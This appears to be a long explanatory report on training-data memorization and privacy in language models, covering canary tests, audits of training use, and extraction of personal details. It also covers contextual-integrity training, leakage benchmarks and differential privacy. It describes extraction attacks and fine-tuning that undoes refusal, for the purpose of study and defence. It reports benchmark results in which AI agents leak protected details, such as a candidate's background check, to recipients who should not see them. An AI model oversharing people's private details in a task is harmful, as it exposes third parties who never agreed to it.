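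However, a visible detail is not always safe. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained models to copy applicants' phone numbers and addresses out of the files. The models memorized little while their performance on new files was improving, but memorized more once training continued past that point. These models had at most a billion parameters, and the tests looked for any statistical difference between applicants inside and outside the training set, a more sensitive standard than ranking codes. The result therefore does not contradict OpenAI's, but it means that a company should stop training when the model stops improving on new examples.

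### Repetition, timing and other canaries

The models needed few repetitions to memorize redacted secrets. In the e-mail task, Qwen3-1.7B reached a median exposure of 4 after eight appearances, ranking the right code about 625th of 10,000. After 16 appearances, the median was at the maximum, and the model often wrote out the code in full. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed only four appearances, so no particular number of repetitions can serve as a general safety limit. Repetition may also be a weaker predictor of memorization in ordinary documents. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that the number of times a name appeared in German hospital records explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often a model produced it.

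Timing mattered as much. Each redacted code appeared eight times in GPT-OSS-20B's training, in the first, middle or last fifth. The table gives the median exposure, with the approximate rank in brackets.

| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 (780th) | 8.74 (23rd) | 13.29 (1st) |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 8.76 (23rd) | 8.16 (35th) | 1.32 (4,000th) |

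The learning rate sets how far each example moves the weights. If it stays constant, later training partly overwrites what the model learned early, so the model retains the latest secrets best. If it falls almost to zero by the end, the latest examples hardly change the model. The two schedules started from different rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule's shape. But all four screenshot models showed the same reversal in a test where the starting rates matched.

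A secret's exposure also depends on which other secrets are in the data. In GPT-OSS-20B, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, and 13.29 when other canaries appeared up to 64 times. The typical code moved from about 970th place to first, although its own record had not changed. Part of the reason may be that the mixed runs contained many more canaries in total, which gave the model more training in linking names to codes. However, in a single trial with the e-mail task, adding 512 canaries that appeared once each did not raise the exposure of the others, so repeating the format many times may not be enough.

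Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a related effect in a setting closer to incidental disclosure. They mixed 20 examples containing unguessable secrets, applicants' "favourite numbers", into about 2,000 ordinary ones. The models memorized the secrets far more than when they trained on the 20 examples alone. Because the ordinary examples kept improving overall performance, training continued for several more rounds, giving the models more chances to memorize the secrets. A developer who watched only overall performance would have thought the training run was healthy. The baker's six-week closure would likewise be a rare detail among routine billing work.

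A company can therefore easily get a reassuring result by accident if it plants visible codes, places canaries late in a run with a falling learning rate, or uses a few canaries that each appear twice. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend that auditors test with the secret hidden, shown and replaced with another, and that they report when each canary appeared. They also warn against treating low exposure for visible codes as a privacy guarantee. Outsiders can learn little from a developer's statement that it "tested for memorization" without these details of how the test was run.

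### What this means for a captured conversation

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to summarise dinner conversations, and in one transcript a guest says she has multiple sclerosis. How much the model stores about her diagnosis should depend on where it appears in the training example.

| Where the diagnosis appears | What the model has to do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In the transcript and in the summary | Copy it | Exposure near 1 in the OpenAI study; some memorization in *TRAP* if training goes on too long |
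| Only in the summary | Predict it from her name and the rest of the talk | Maximum exposure after 4 to 32 appearances, depending on the model and task |
| Only in the transcript, with no score for predicting the transcript | Read it | No test in the OpenAI study; mixed results from hospital records |
| In a transcript that the model learns to predict word by word | Predict it when it first comes up | Memorization throughout training in *TRAP* |

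The second row shows that cleaning data can increase memorization. If the company blanks out every diagnosis in its transcripts but uses summaries written from the originals, it recreates the redacted condition, in which the models stored the most. Leaving the diagnosis in both places would probably have led to less memorization, although more people might have read it. The same mistake could happen with the billing session if a filter removed the baker's name from her e-mail but missed it in the agent's final reply. TrajLong's method of putting the same false name everywhere avoids the problem, because the real name is no longer there to learn.

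The OpenAI study offers no direct evidence for the third row, because every one of its secrets was in the reply. It therefore doesn't show that a detail the model only reads leaves even less behind than one it copies. Szep and colleagues looked at names that appeared only in the inputs. Given the 50 tokens before a name in the discharge summaries and the name's first letter, a one-billion-parameter model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards. However, both totals covered only 15 different names, and for an eight-billion-parameter model the number of correct completions fell from 83 to 48. The experiment shows that keeping personal details out of the replies is not a reliable safeguard, though not that models generally store what they read.

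The last row applies to companies that skip the summaries and fine-tune on the transcripts themselves. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned on student essays that contained stand-ins for real e-mail addresses and phone numbers. A model can't work out an author's phone number from the rest of the essay, so it has to store the number to predict it. Memorization rose from the start of training, while the model was still getting better at predicting new essays. A detail repeated within one transcript falls under two of the rows, because the model must predict the first mention but can copy the later ones.

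A diagnosis also differs from a four-digit code. If someone mentions fatigue, numb fingers and a neurologist, "multiple sclerosis" is fairly easy to guess, so the model would have less to memorize. A test for exact codes would also miss a reworded diagnosis. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that applying their results to abstract facts about a person would be a bigger leap than applying them to something like a social security number. They used only simple queries, and a determined attacker might recover more. Their experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning, so the table should not be extended to pretraining or reinforcement learning.

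### Detecting training use from outside

The copying result suggests that the guest's secret is less likely to leak, but also that it is harder to prove a company trained on it. A suspicious customer might put an invented phone number into a chat, wait for the next version of the model and ask for the number. If the company had trained on the chat as an input paired with a reply that repeated the number, the model would probably have learned to copy the number from the input rather than to recall it, and the customer would find nothing even though the company had used her data.

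Reinforcement learning fine-tuning makes this kind of test harder still, because the model learns from scores given to its replies and has no text to reproduce. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a change in behaviour instead of a stored secret. Their method is meant for a service that lets users upload documents and rate its answers, and that promises not to train on the documents. The auditor uses the service as an ordinary customer and does the following:

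1. She puts a rare marker into a document, such as "Protocol Marker" followed by random letters and digits.
2. She adds an instruction to her question: if the document contains the marker, the answer must include a particular odd string. The researchers tried emoji, repeated punctuation and meaningless capitals such as ZXYPRKLMQST.
3. She tends to give better ratings to answers that contain the string when the marker is present.
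4. After the company updates its model, she uploads new documents, with and without the marker, and checks whether the marker makes the string more likely.

If the company trains on the question, the answer and the rating but leaves out the document, the model has little chance to learn that the marker in the document matters. If the company includes the document, the reward model, a program that learns to predict users' ratings, comes to prefer the string whenever the marker is there. The assistant then picks up some of that preference. The auditor's score is the average of

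log p(string | document with marker) − log p(string | same document without marker),

where both terms use the same question and the same opening words of the answer.

To test how well this works, Chen and colleagues trained 100 models on each of two datasets, RepliQA (questions about documents) and QMSum (meeting summaries). For each dataset, they trained 50 models in compliance with the rule and 50 in breach of it. The planted examples made up 1 per cent of the training data. The researchers set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the compliant models. At that threshold, it caught 67 per cent of the non-compliant models on RepliQA and 60 per cent on QMSum. The RepliQA figure is imprecise, with an interval from 33 to 77 per cent, partly because the threshold depends on the scores of the five or so highest-scoring compliant models.

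The effect in each model was tiny. On RepliQA, the average score was about 0.08, meaning the marker made the string roughly 8 per cent more likely. The reward models had learned a much stronger preference, but by the researchers' measure only 17 to 23 per cent of it reached the final assistant. Planting the examples did not noticeably affect the quality of the models' answers, so a company's usual performance tests would not reveal the audit.

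For comparison, the researchers tried an ordinary text canary, a random string of ten tokens in the document. They trained models as before and checked whether those that had seen the string gave it a higher probability. The test flagged 10 per cent of the models that had seen the string and 10 per cent of those that had not, which is no better than chance. A company could pass a conventional memorization test and still have used its customers' documents in reinforcement learning. The comparison used only 30 models of each kind. All the models in the study were also small, at around two billion parameters, and larger ones might retain more text.

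### What an outside audit needs and what it can prove

The auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to individual tokens. Some OpenAI and Google APIs provide them, but not for every model, and a company can withdraw them. Without them, she would have to count how often the string appears in ordinary answers. If it normally appeared in 1 per cent of answers and the marker raised that by 8 per cent, to 1.08 per cent, she would need roughly 250,000 answers with the marker and as many without it to detect the difference reliably.

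The auditor also needs to supply enough of the training data. The signal was clear when planted examples made up 1 per cent of the data, weaker at 0.5 per cent and almost absent at 0.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues think 1 per cent is realistic because published reinforcement learning datasets have held about 31,000 to 144,000 interactions, so an auditor would need between 310 and 1,440 planted examples. That seems optimistic for a large chatbot company. If the company selected ten million rated conversations, 100,000 of them would have to be planted, and its filters might well remove answers that contain ZXYPRKLMQST.

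Setting the threshold is also difficult. The researchers could compare scores against 50 models that had not been trained on the planted markers, but a real auditor has only one model and does not know whether it was. She could prepare a large set of markers, plant a random half in her documents, hold back the rest, and compare the two halves' scores on that model. The planted markers should score higher only if the company trained on her documents. The study did not test this method.

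Even a correctly set threshold would leave considerable doubt about any one company. In the experiment, half the models were violators, so about 87 per cent of the flags on RepliQA were right. If only 10 companies in 100 broke their promise, the same test would flag about seven of them and nine honest companies, so most flagged companies would be innocent. A flag would be a good reason for a regulator to demand the company's training records, but weak evidence on its own. A negative result would be even weaker evidence, since the test misses a third or more of violators under laboratory conditions.

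A positive result would only suggest that the company includes customers' documents in reinforcement learning, without showing that it used any particular document. The test is not designed to detect training on the questions and answers themselves, because the "honest" models in the experiment trained on those too. It works only for material the auditor planted in advance. The baker sent her e-mail before anyone thought of auditing the coding agent, and she has no account through which to upload documents or rate replies. To learn whether a model had trained on her e-mail, she would need someone with access to the company's records to check them.

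## Recovering personal details from trained models, and training models to withhold them

A planted code is easy to score because a model has almost no chance of guessing the one right answer. Ordinary personal details are harder to judge. If a model completes a stranger's name with "lives in Chicago", it may have memorized that fact from a conversation or just guessed a large city. In 2026, two research teams tried to recover such details from models fine-tuned on conversations. How much they found depends on how strictly one excludes lucky guesses. Developers also train models to withhold personal information, which can prevent some leaks without removing anything from the weights.

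### Bookings, medical questions and legal advice

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on MultiWOZ, a collection of 8,438 dialogues about booking restaurants, hotels, trains and the like. A booking bot keeps a running record of what the customer wants, such as Spanish food at 19:00 for three people. The bot is trained to predict that record but not the customer's words. The researchers tested whether they could extract the records from the model without the conversations that produced them.

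They started with no information about any customer, collected 10,000 outputs, and used the model's probabilities to pick the 100 most likely to come from the training data. With their best ranking method, 42 of the 100 matched a training record. They then supplied part of a real record, as someone who knew half of a person's travel plans might. This recovered thousands of records, and in the best case more than 70 per cent of the top-ranked ones were correct.

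Supplying more of the record made the rest harder to recover, up to about six items. Earlier research had suggested that more context makes extraction easier. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition. The bot updates its record at every turn, so a price range mentioned at the start of a ten-turn conversation appears in the training data ten times, while a phone number given at the end appears once. A company that trained on running summaries of meetings would repeat early remarks in the same way.

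Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, used conversations more like the dinner guest's. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, assigned them to invented people, and had a language model write further turns in which the person wanted help with, for example, an e-mail to a doctor. The invented personal details appeared in the assistant's replies. After fine-tuning a model on these conversations, they gave it a person's name and checked whether the right detail was among its 50 best guesses. They also tested the model before fine-tuning, when it had not been trained on these people's details.

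The table gives their results for the medical conversations, where the attacker knew only the name.

| Model | Detail | Correct within 50 guesses, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | E-mail address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | City | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | E-mail address | 5.5% | 13.2% |

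An attacker would still have to work out which of the 50 guesses was right. With only five guesses, the Qwen model found 4.6 per cent of the e-mail addresses. Larger models leaked more. When the attacker also had a short summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning raised the five-guess rate for e-mail addresses by 13.8 percentage points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 4.8 points in the 7-billion one, but did not raise it in the 3-billion one.

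### Telling a leak from a lucky guess

The "before" column shows why a correct answer does not prove memorization. The original Qwen model correctly guessed nearly 8 per cent of the e-mail addresses of people who did not exist, because addresses often follow names. Furukawa and Oprea also left New York and Los Angeles out of the city test, because the original model answered almost every question with one of those two cities.

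Subtracting the "before" figure removes most of this guesswork but perhaps not all of it, because fine-tuning on thousands of invented addresses also teaches a model what such addresses usually look like. That would help it guess the addresses of people who were not in the data. Testing the fine-tuned model on new invented people would separate that skill from memory. The 0.19 per cent rate for dates of birth is no evidence of memorization, since fifty random dates from a 60-year span would include the right one about 0.23 per cent of the time.

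The booking study is more exposed to this problem. Zhang and colleagues counted a record as recovered if all its items appeared together in some training record, and one of their examples is a train on a Friday for two people. If parties range from one to eight people, there are only 56 combinations of day and party size, and 8,438 dialogues probably include nearly all of them. A model could produce a matching record without having seen any of the data. For single items, the researchers' best result was 100 per cent, but an item counted if it appeared anywhere in the training data, even in someone else's booking. The longer records are better evidence, particularly those with a name or phone number.

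In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) checked extracted e-mail addresses against a list of real ones from the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. American regulators had made the archive public during an investigation, and it later became part of the Pile, a large training collection. The researchers counted an address only if it appeared in both the original archive and the Pile's copy. Extraction increased with model size and with repetition in the training data. Checking against the list excludes addresses that merely look real, but it cannot exclude all guesses, because many Enron addresses consist of the employee's first and last names.

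For longer text, researchers can use the length of a match as evidence of memorization. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, since a passage that long hardly ever recurs by chance. Cooper was criticising *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, whose headline result was that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books. That figure pooled matches as short as five words from 100 attempts at each passage, and every prompt contained a summary of the passage. A model prompted with a summary in which Frodo and Sam go to a marsh one night may well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized any book. Cooper accepts that the models also produced some passages hundreds of words long, which chance cannot explain. *Alignment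 Whack-a-Mole* lacked a negative control, which would have applied the same procedure to books published after the models' training, where every match would be a false alarm.

The guest's diagnosis is only two words long, so the 37-word rule cannot apply to it. For short details, the strength of the evidence for memorization depends on how unlikely a correct guess would be. A ten-digit phone number linked to the right name is strong evidence, because there are ten billion possible numbers. "Multiple sclerosis" after a conversation about numb fingers is weak evidence, and only a comparison with a model that never saw her transcript could strengthen it. An individual can rarely make that comparison, because the company would have to train the other model. Even a correct guess exposes her, because a stranger who reads it learns as much about her health as they would from a memorized fact.

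### Thin evidence on speech

Most ambient devices start by recording sound, but there is much less research on what speech models reveal. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) replaced a name in a recording with noise and checked whether a speech recogniser would fill it in. In their example, the noise covers the name of a man with Lyme disease. The model was first trained on audio without transcripts, and the team then trained it to transcribe using other recordings with the formal names removed.

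The recogniser supplied the exact name for about 1.5 per cent of roughly 1,000 clips from its original training audio, and for none of about 80 clips it had never heard. The second group is too small to show much, because a true rate of 1.5 per cent would still give no hits in 80 clips about 30 per cent of the time. Removing the names before the original training was a better control, and it cut the rate to between 0 and 0.3 per cent. Jagielski and colleagues report that an earlier attack on recognisers trained directly on audio with transcripts recovered 11.8 per cent of names. All these results come from audiobooks, in which one narrator reads clearly, and the rates could be quite different for people talking over each other at dinner.

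*Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) reports that a test using sped-up speech also detected memorization in large speech recognisers. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found little evidence of memorization in two newer models, which combine audio processing with general language ability. Tests for whether a clip had been in the training set often worked only because the training recordings sounded different from the others. With that difference controlled, the tests did little better than chance. The paper warns, however, that a model may still link a speaker's voice to what the person said.

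Models can also reveal personal details without having memorized them. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) concerns models that infer personal attributes from the sound of someone's voice, which is a risk even for people whose recordings were never used in training.

### What a silent model may still hold

If a company's testers ask for the guest's diagnosis and the model declines to answer, the diagnosis may still be in its weights. As Cooper points out, text has to be in the weights before anyone can extract it, but a given extraction method may fail to recover text that is there.

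After chat models are trained to behave as assistants, standard extraction methods recover little of their training data. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando, Florian Tramèr and others fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and got it to produce pieces of New York Times articles. The articles came from the model's earlier training, not from the fine-tuning data, so the assistant's normal behaviour had hidden the text without erasing it.

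This limits how well refusal can protect privacy. Brown and colleagues sort the methods for keeping private text out of a model's memory into two groups, cleaning the data and limiting what training can learn from each record, and refusal belongs to neither. Furukawa and Oprea make the same point about output filters, which developers can add easily and without retraining, but which leave the memorized link between a person and a detail in place.

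Cleaning the data also has drawbacks. Presidio, the standard removal tool, missed nearly half of the mentions of places in Furukawa and Oprea's data and mistook some medicine doses for dates of birth. A model trained on the cleaned medical conversations also put placeholders such as "PERSON" into its replies. When requests needed personal details, only 64.3 per cent of its answers were free of placeholders, compared with all of the ordinary model's answers. A model that can never use personal details is a poor assistant for tasks such as writing a patient's letter to her doctor, which should include her name.

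### Teaching a model which details to share

Lan, Inan and colleagues, working at Microsoft and several universities, tried to train that judgement directly. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* treats contextual integrity as something a model can reason about before it answers. Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), explains the method in full.

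The team had GPT-4 write about 700 short scenarios in which an assistant must do something for a user, such as send an e-mail. Each scenario follows one of three transmission principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent. It includes both details the task requires and details the assistant should withhold. In one outline, the task requires a name, the date of an event and the number of guests, and the assistant should leave out financial details and medical history.

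The model first writes out its reasoning about each detail and then gives its answer. A program searches the answer for keywords and computes a reward:

R = (required keywords present ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present ÷ all restricted keywords)

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. If each detail in the outline counts as one keyword, an answer with all three required details and neither restricted one scores 1. If it also reveals the medical history, it scores 1 − ½ = 0.5. An answer that includes none of the details scores 0, so a useful reply that leaks one of the two restricted details scores higher than a reply that withholds both but leaves out everything required. The model tries each task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above their group's average more likely. If every other attempt in the group scores lower than the one with the leak,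 training reinforces the leak.

On new scenarios of the same kind, Qwen2.5-7B withheld everything it should have in 75.0 per cent of cases after training, up from 46.9 per cent. In 48.4 per cent of cases, up from 29.7 per cent, it did so and also included every required detail. The team then used PrivacyLens, a separate test with human annotations, in which assistants work with tools and longer histories. The table, from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, gives the share of replies that leaked something, with a helpfulness score from 0 to 3 in brackets.

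| Model | Original | Told to reason about context | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% (1.78) | 28.8% (1.17) | 31.1% (1.84) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% (1.99) | 44.8% (2.13) | 33.7% (2.08) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% (1.05) | 21.3% (1.29) | 18.5% (1.18) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% (2.37) | 42.8% (2.27) | 33.9% (2.30) |

The improvement is impressive for 700 invented examples, and three of the four models leaked much less while staying roughly as helpful as before. Llama's overall leakage did not fall. It had started low partly because the model was so unhelpful, but among its helpful replies leakage fell from 38.9 to 29.4 per cent. About a third of the replies from the two Qwen models still leaked. The keyword search is also crude, as Lan acknowledges. If the restricted phrase is "multiple sclerosis", the search finds no leak in a reply that mentions the guest's neurologist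 and her trouble walking.

Microsoft also built PrivacyChecker, which leaves the model unchanged and instructs it to list and judge each information flow before replying. On PrivacyLens, it cut GPT-4o's leakage from 33.1 to 8.3 per cent. It worked less well on complicated tasks. When OpenAI's o3 used three live tools, leakage fell only from 28.6 to 16.7 per cent.

All these tests placed the secret in the model's context window, and none measured whether a model would reveal a secret from its weights. The training may carry over to memorized details, but the results do not show that it does. A keyword list for one task is also of little use when a stranger asks about the guest by name.

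### How agents performed in October 2026

AgentCIScope, a benchmark by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests agents in working copies of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Google Docs. In one of its 936 tasks, a recruiter asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent finds the candidate's background check among the files and includes it, although nobody asked for it. Another language model reads each session and judges whether a protected detail reached someone who should not have it.

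Of the 12 agents, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code leaked something least often, in 32.5 per cent of the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software did so most often, in 94.4 per cent. All 12 completed more than 93 per cent of the tasks, so the leaks did not come from a general lack of ability. The surrounding software also affected the results, as Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, a different agent program.

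These rates are much higher than ordinary users should expect, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to tempt agents into oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that needs no other documents, and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked. The rates are still useful for comparing agents and types of detail. On average, agents leaked 17.1 per cent of the credit-card details but 76.5 per cent of the booking details and 84.7 per cent of the personal preferences. They seem to have learned which kinds of information look sensitive, which is a different skill from judging who should receive what. The incidental disclosures in a recorded conversation are mostly like the details that agents leaked more often, since people talk about a trip or a marriage at dinner far more than they read out a card number.

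Over five runs, the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once rose from 32.5 to 46.0 per cent. If the runs had been independent, it would have reached 86 per cent, so most of the failures come from particular tasks and fewer from chance. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a similar result from CIMemories, a test of assistants that remember their users. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1 to 9.6 per cent as the number of tasks went from 1 to 40, and to 25.1 per cent when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. Telling models to be careful about privacy made them share everything or nothing. A company that tests each request only once will underestimate what a persistent user can obtain.

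### The objection that this is not contextual integrity

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models borrows Nissenbaum's vocabulary and leaves out much of her theory. They require four tenets:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of information.
2. Appropriate flows conform with privacy norms.
3. Describing a flow takes all five of Nissenbaum's parameters.
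4. The contextual integrity heuristic, Nissenbaum's layered evaluation of interests, values and purposes, decides whether a norm is ethically legitimate.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine earlier works, including PrivacyLens. Most specified all five parameters, but only one treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information. The others measured leaks of sensitive data, compliance with law, or whether more was shared than a task needed. None satisfied the second or fourth tenet. The works took their norms from statutes or surveys, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept neither as a substitute for contextual norms. For example, photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy, and patients may dislike the disease-reporting rule that Nissenbaum defends.

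The same objections apply to the newer work. Lan and colleagues let GPT-4 decide which details were restricted. Their outline for an event booking puts medical history off limits, but that includes a guest's severe nut allergy, which the caterer needs to know about. A model trained on that label would learn to withhold something the setting requires. Guo and colleagues drew on seven privacy laws and on a language model playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, and they protected a detail only if all three objected to sharing it. This avoids many false accusations, but the three are versions of one model, and requiring them to agree removes the disputed cases in which the fourth tenet would matter most. Even the background check is debatable, since some employers expect the hiring manager to read it.

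Lan's dissertation replies that norms vary and change, so no system will capture them completely, but even partial adherence can make an agent more trustworthy. This is a fair defence of the engineering, because an assistant has to handle the background check today, and one that sends it out less often is better for most candidates. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu don't call such work useless either, but they say researchers should claim less, for instance that they took inspiration from the theory to reduce unnecessary sharing.

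Their criticism is most damaging when someone treats a benchmark score as proof that a model handles personal details appropriately. The score measures how often the model followed the labels, so someone still has to justify the labels. A hospital could have doctors and patients agree on rules for its assistant, then train the assistant with Lan's method, which allows the lists of required and restricted details to change. The training would then enforce norms that people had chosen for good reasons, instead of norms that GPT-4 had generated.

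### Restraint as an excuse for training

A company that trained on the dinner guest's remark might cite such results to argue that she has lost nothing, because its model has learned to withhold health information and its testers cannot get her diagnosis out.

Training a model to withhold personal details only partly addresses leakage, since someone who can fine-tune the model may undo that training. It does not address the complaint that the details were wrongly reused, because the reuse happened when the model was trained on them.

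Lan and colleagues trained their models to withhold secrets without using any real person's secrets, so the company doesn't need her transcript to train a model to do the same. It needs some other justification for including the transcript, such as improving speech recognition, and has to weigh that against the terms on which she spoke.

Restraint should still count in that weighing, because a lower risk of exposure matters to the people in the data and could decide a close case in which no settled norm applies. It matters more when a speaker has agreed to the training on condition that strangers never learn what she said, because restraint then helps the developer honour her terms. This second reason doesn't apply to the dinner guest, who was never asked and so set no terms.

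## Differential privacy: training on private text with a mathematical limit on leakage

Training a model to withhold the dinner guest's diagnosis leaves the diagnosis in the weights, where an attacker may still find it. Differential privacy limits how much her transcript can affect the weights. It is a property of the training procedure, so a developer can prove that it holds without predicting which attacks people will try.

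### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. The definition compares two training sets, D and D′, which are identical except that only one contains the guest's transcript. Training involves chance, so either set could produce many different models. As Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, state it, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

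Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The condition must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the transcript can affect the model's output. At ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If an assistant trained without the transcript had a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering "multiple sclerosis" to a question about the guest, training on the transcript could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in 1,000, plus δ.

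The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases that break the limit set by ε. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers usually make it much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. Otherwise, a program that picked one of n people at random and published her entire record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

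*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that, when δ is small, machine-learning researchers call ε = 1 strong and ε = 10 reasonable. "Reasonable" is generous, because at ε = 10 the formula alone guarantees little protection. If an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that a company did or did not use the guest's transcript, then, ignoring δ, studying the model could make him at most 73 per cent sure that it did at ε = 1, 88 per cent at ε = 2 and 99.995 per cent at ε = 10. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually achieve less.

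Differential privacy does not stop a model from drawing on general knowledge. If the model learns from other people's transcripts that numb fingers and fatigue can indicate multiple sclerosis, someone who knows the guest's symptoms may be able to use it to infer her diagnosis. The same inference would have been possible without her transcript, so it does not count as a leak under the definition.

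### Private training, step by step

The standard method, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, changes ordinary training in two places. A gradient is the list of adjustments to the weights that would make the model predict a given record better. In each step of private training, the software does the following:

1. It draws a random batch of about B records.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each record.
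3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the sum and divides by B.
5. It adjusts the weights by a small multiple of the result.

Steps 3 and 4 are the new ones. Together they produce

(1/B) × [Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + noise],

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient, and the noise for each weight comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σC. The developer chooses σ, the noise multiplier.

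Suppose B is 10,000, and C and σ are both 1. The model assigns a low probability to the guest's diagnosis, so her transcript has a gradient of length 8, which clipping reduces to 1. Including her transcript therefore moves the sum by at most one standard deviation of the noise, and someone who saw the noisy sum could not reliably tell whether her transcript was in the batch. Now suppose 3,000 of the transcripts share a pattern in how people talk over dinner, and each moves the sum by 0.5 in the same direction. Together they move it by 1,500, which is far larger than the noise. The model can therefore learn what many records have in common while learning very little from any one of them.

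The developer must also track the total privacy loss, because each step reveals a little and a training run may have 100,000 steps. Adding up the worst case for every step would give an ε too large to be useful. Accounting software calculates a much smaller total by using the fact that batches are random and most don't include the guest. Developers usually set a target for ε and then calculate the σ needed to meet it.

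Once training is over, nothing anyone does with the model can weaken the guarantee, provided they do not go back to the training data. The guarantee holds even if an attacker fine-tunes the model, inspects its weights or asks it a million questions. This is an advantage over refusal training, which fine-tuning may undo. But if the company trains a second model on the same transcript, the privacy losses from the two runs add up.

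### Protecting a person instead of a record

So far, the protected unit has been one record. A developer can instead protect everything one user contributed, so that D and D′ differ by all of that user's records. The software then averages the gradients of each user's records and clips the average. The practical guide *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) says that user-level guarantees are often the most meaningful, but that the standard algorithm protects single examples.

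Chua and colleagues used the Enron e-mails to show why the choice matters. Half the senders had written two training records or fewer, but one had written 5,049. Under record-level protection, that sender's habits and secrets could affect the model thousands of times.

User-level protection made the model worse at predicting text. The researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on up to ten e-mails from each sender and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between. Perplexity was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1.

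More recent work has narrowed the quality gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning, but Wu (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, still describes it as substantial. *DP-LAC* (2026) provides user-level protection for language models fine-tuned across many people's devices. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) returns to the Enron e-mails but uses them only to decide how much of each public dataset to train on. It caps the number of e-mails per user in each update so that a prolific writer cannot dominate. But user-level protection is not yet standard. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), which trains models on people's choices between replies, protects single records and leaves protecting whole users to future work.

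### When a secret appears more than once

Suppose the guest's diagnosis appears in ten transcripts and the company protects each one at ε = 2. Removing her secret means removing all ten records, and the basic bound for a group of k records is kε, or 20 here. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, an outcome that was almost impossible without those transcripts could become certain with them. The allowance δ also grows, and the basic formula would raise a starting value of 10⁻¹⁰ to nearly 0.008. Chua and colleagues note that tighter bounds exist for private gradient training, but these also weaken as the group grows.

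A model may not learn a secret even when the privacy bound is weak. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times. But the experiment was small, and a company with far more data can use larger batches, in which the same noise hides less. A large model might therefore learn a secret that appeared 900 times.

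### Three systems in use

Google and Apple have both applied differential privacy to language products, but they protect different things.

| System | Protected unit | Parameters | Cost in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gboard keyboard models | Everything one device contributes | ε from 0.994 to 13.69 in early 2024, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰; at most about 4.7 for a model tested in 2026 | No clear change in typing speed or corrections in the 2026 test |
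| Google's VaultGemma | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 11.2 per cent on a trivia test, against 39.8 for a similar ordinary model |
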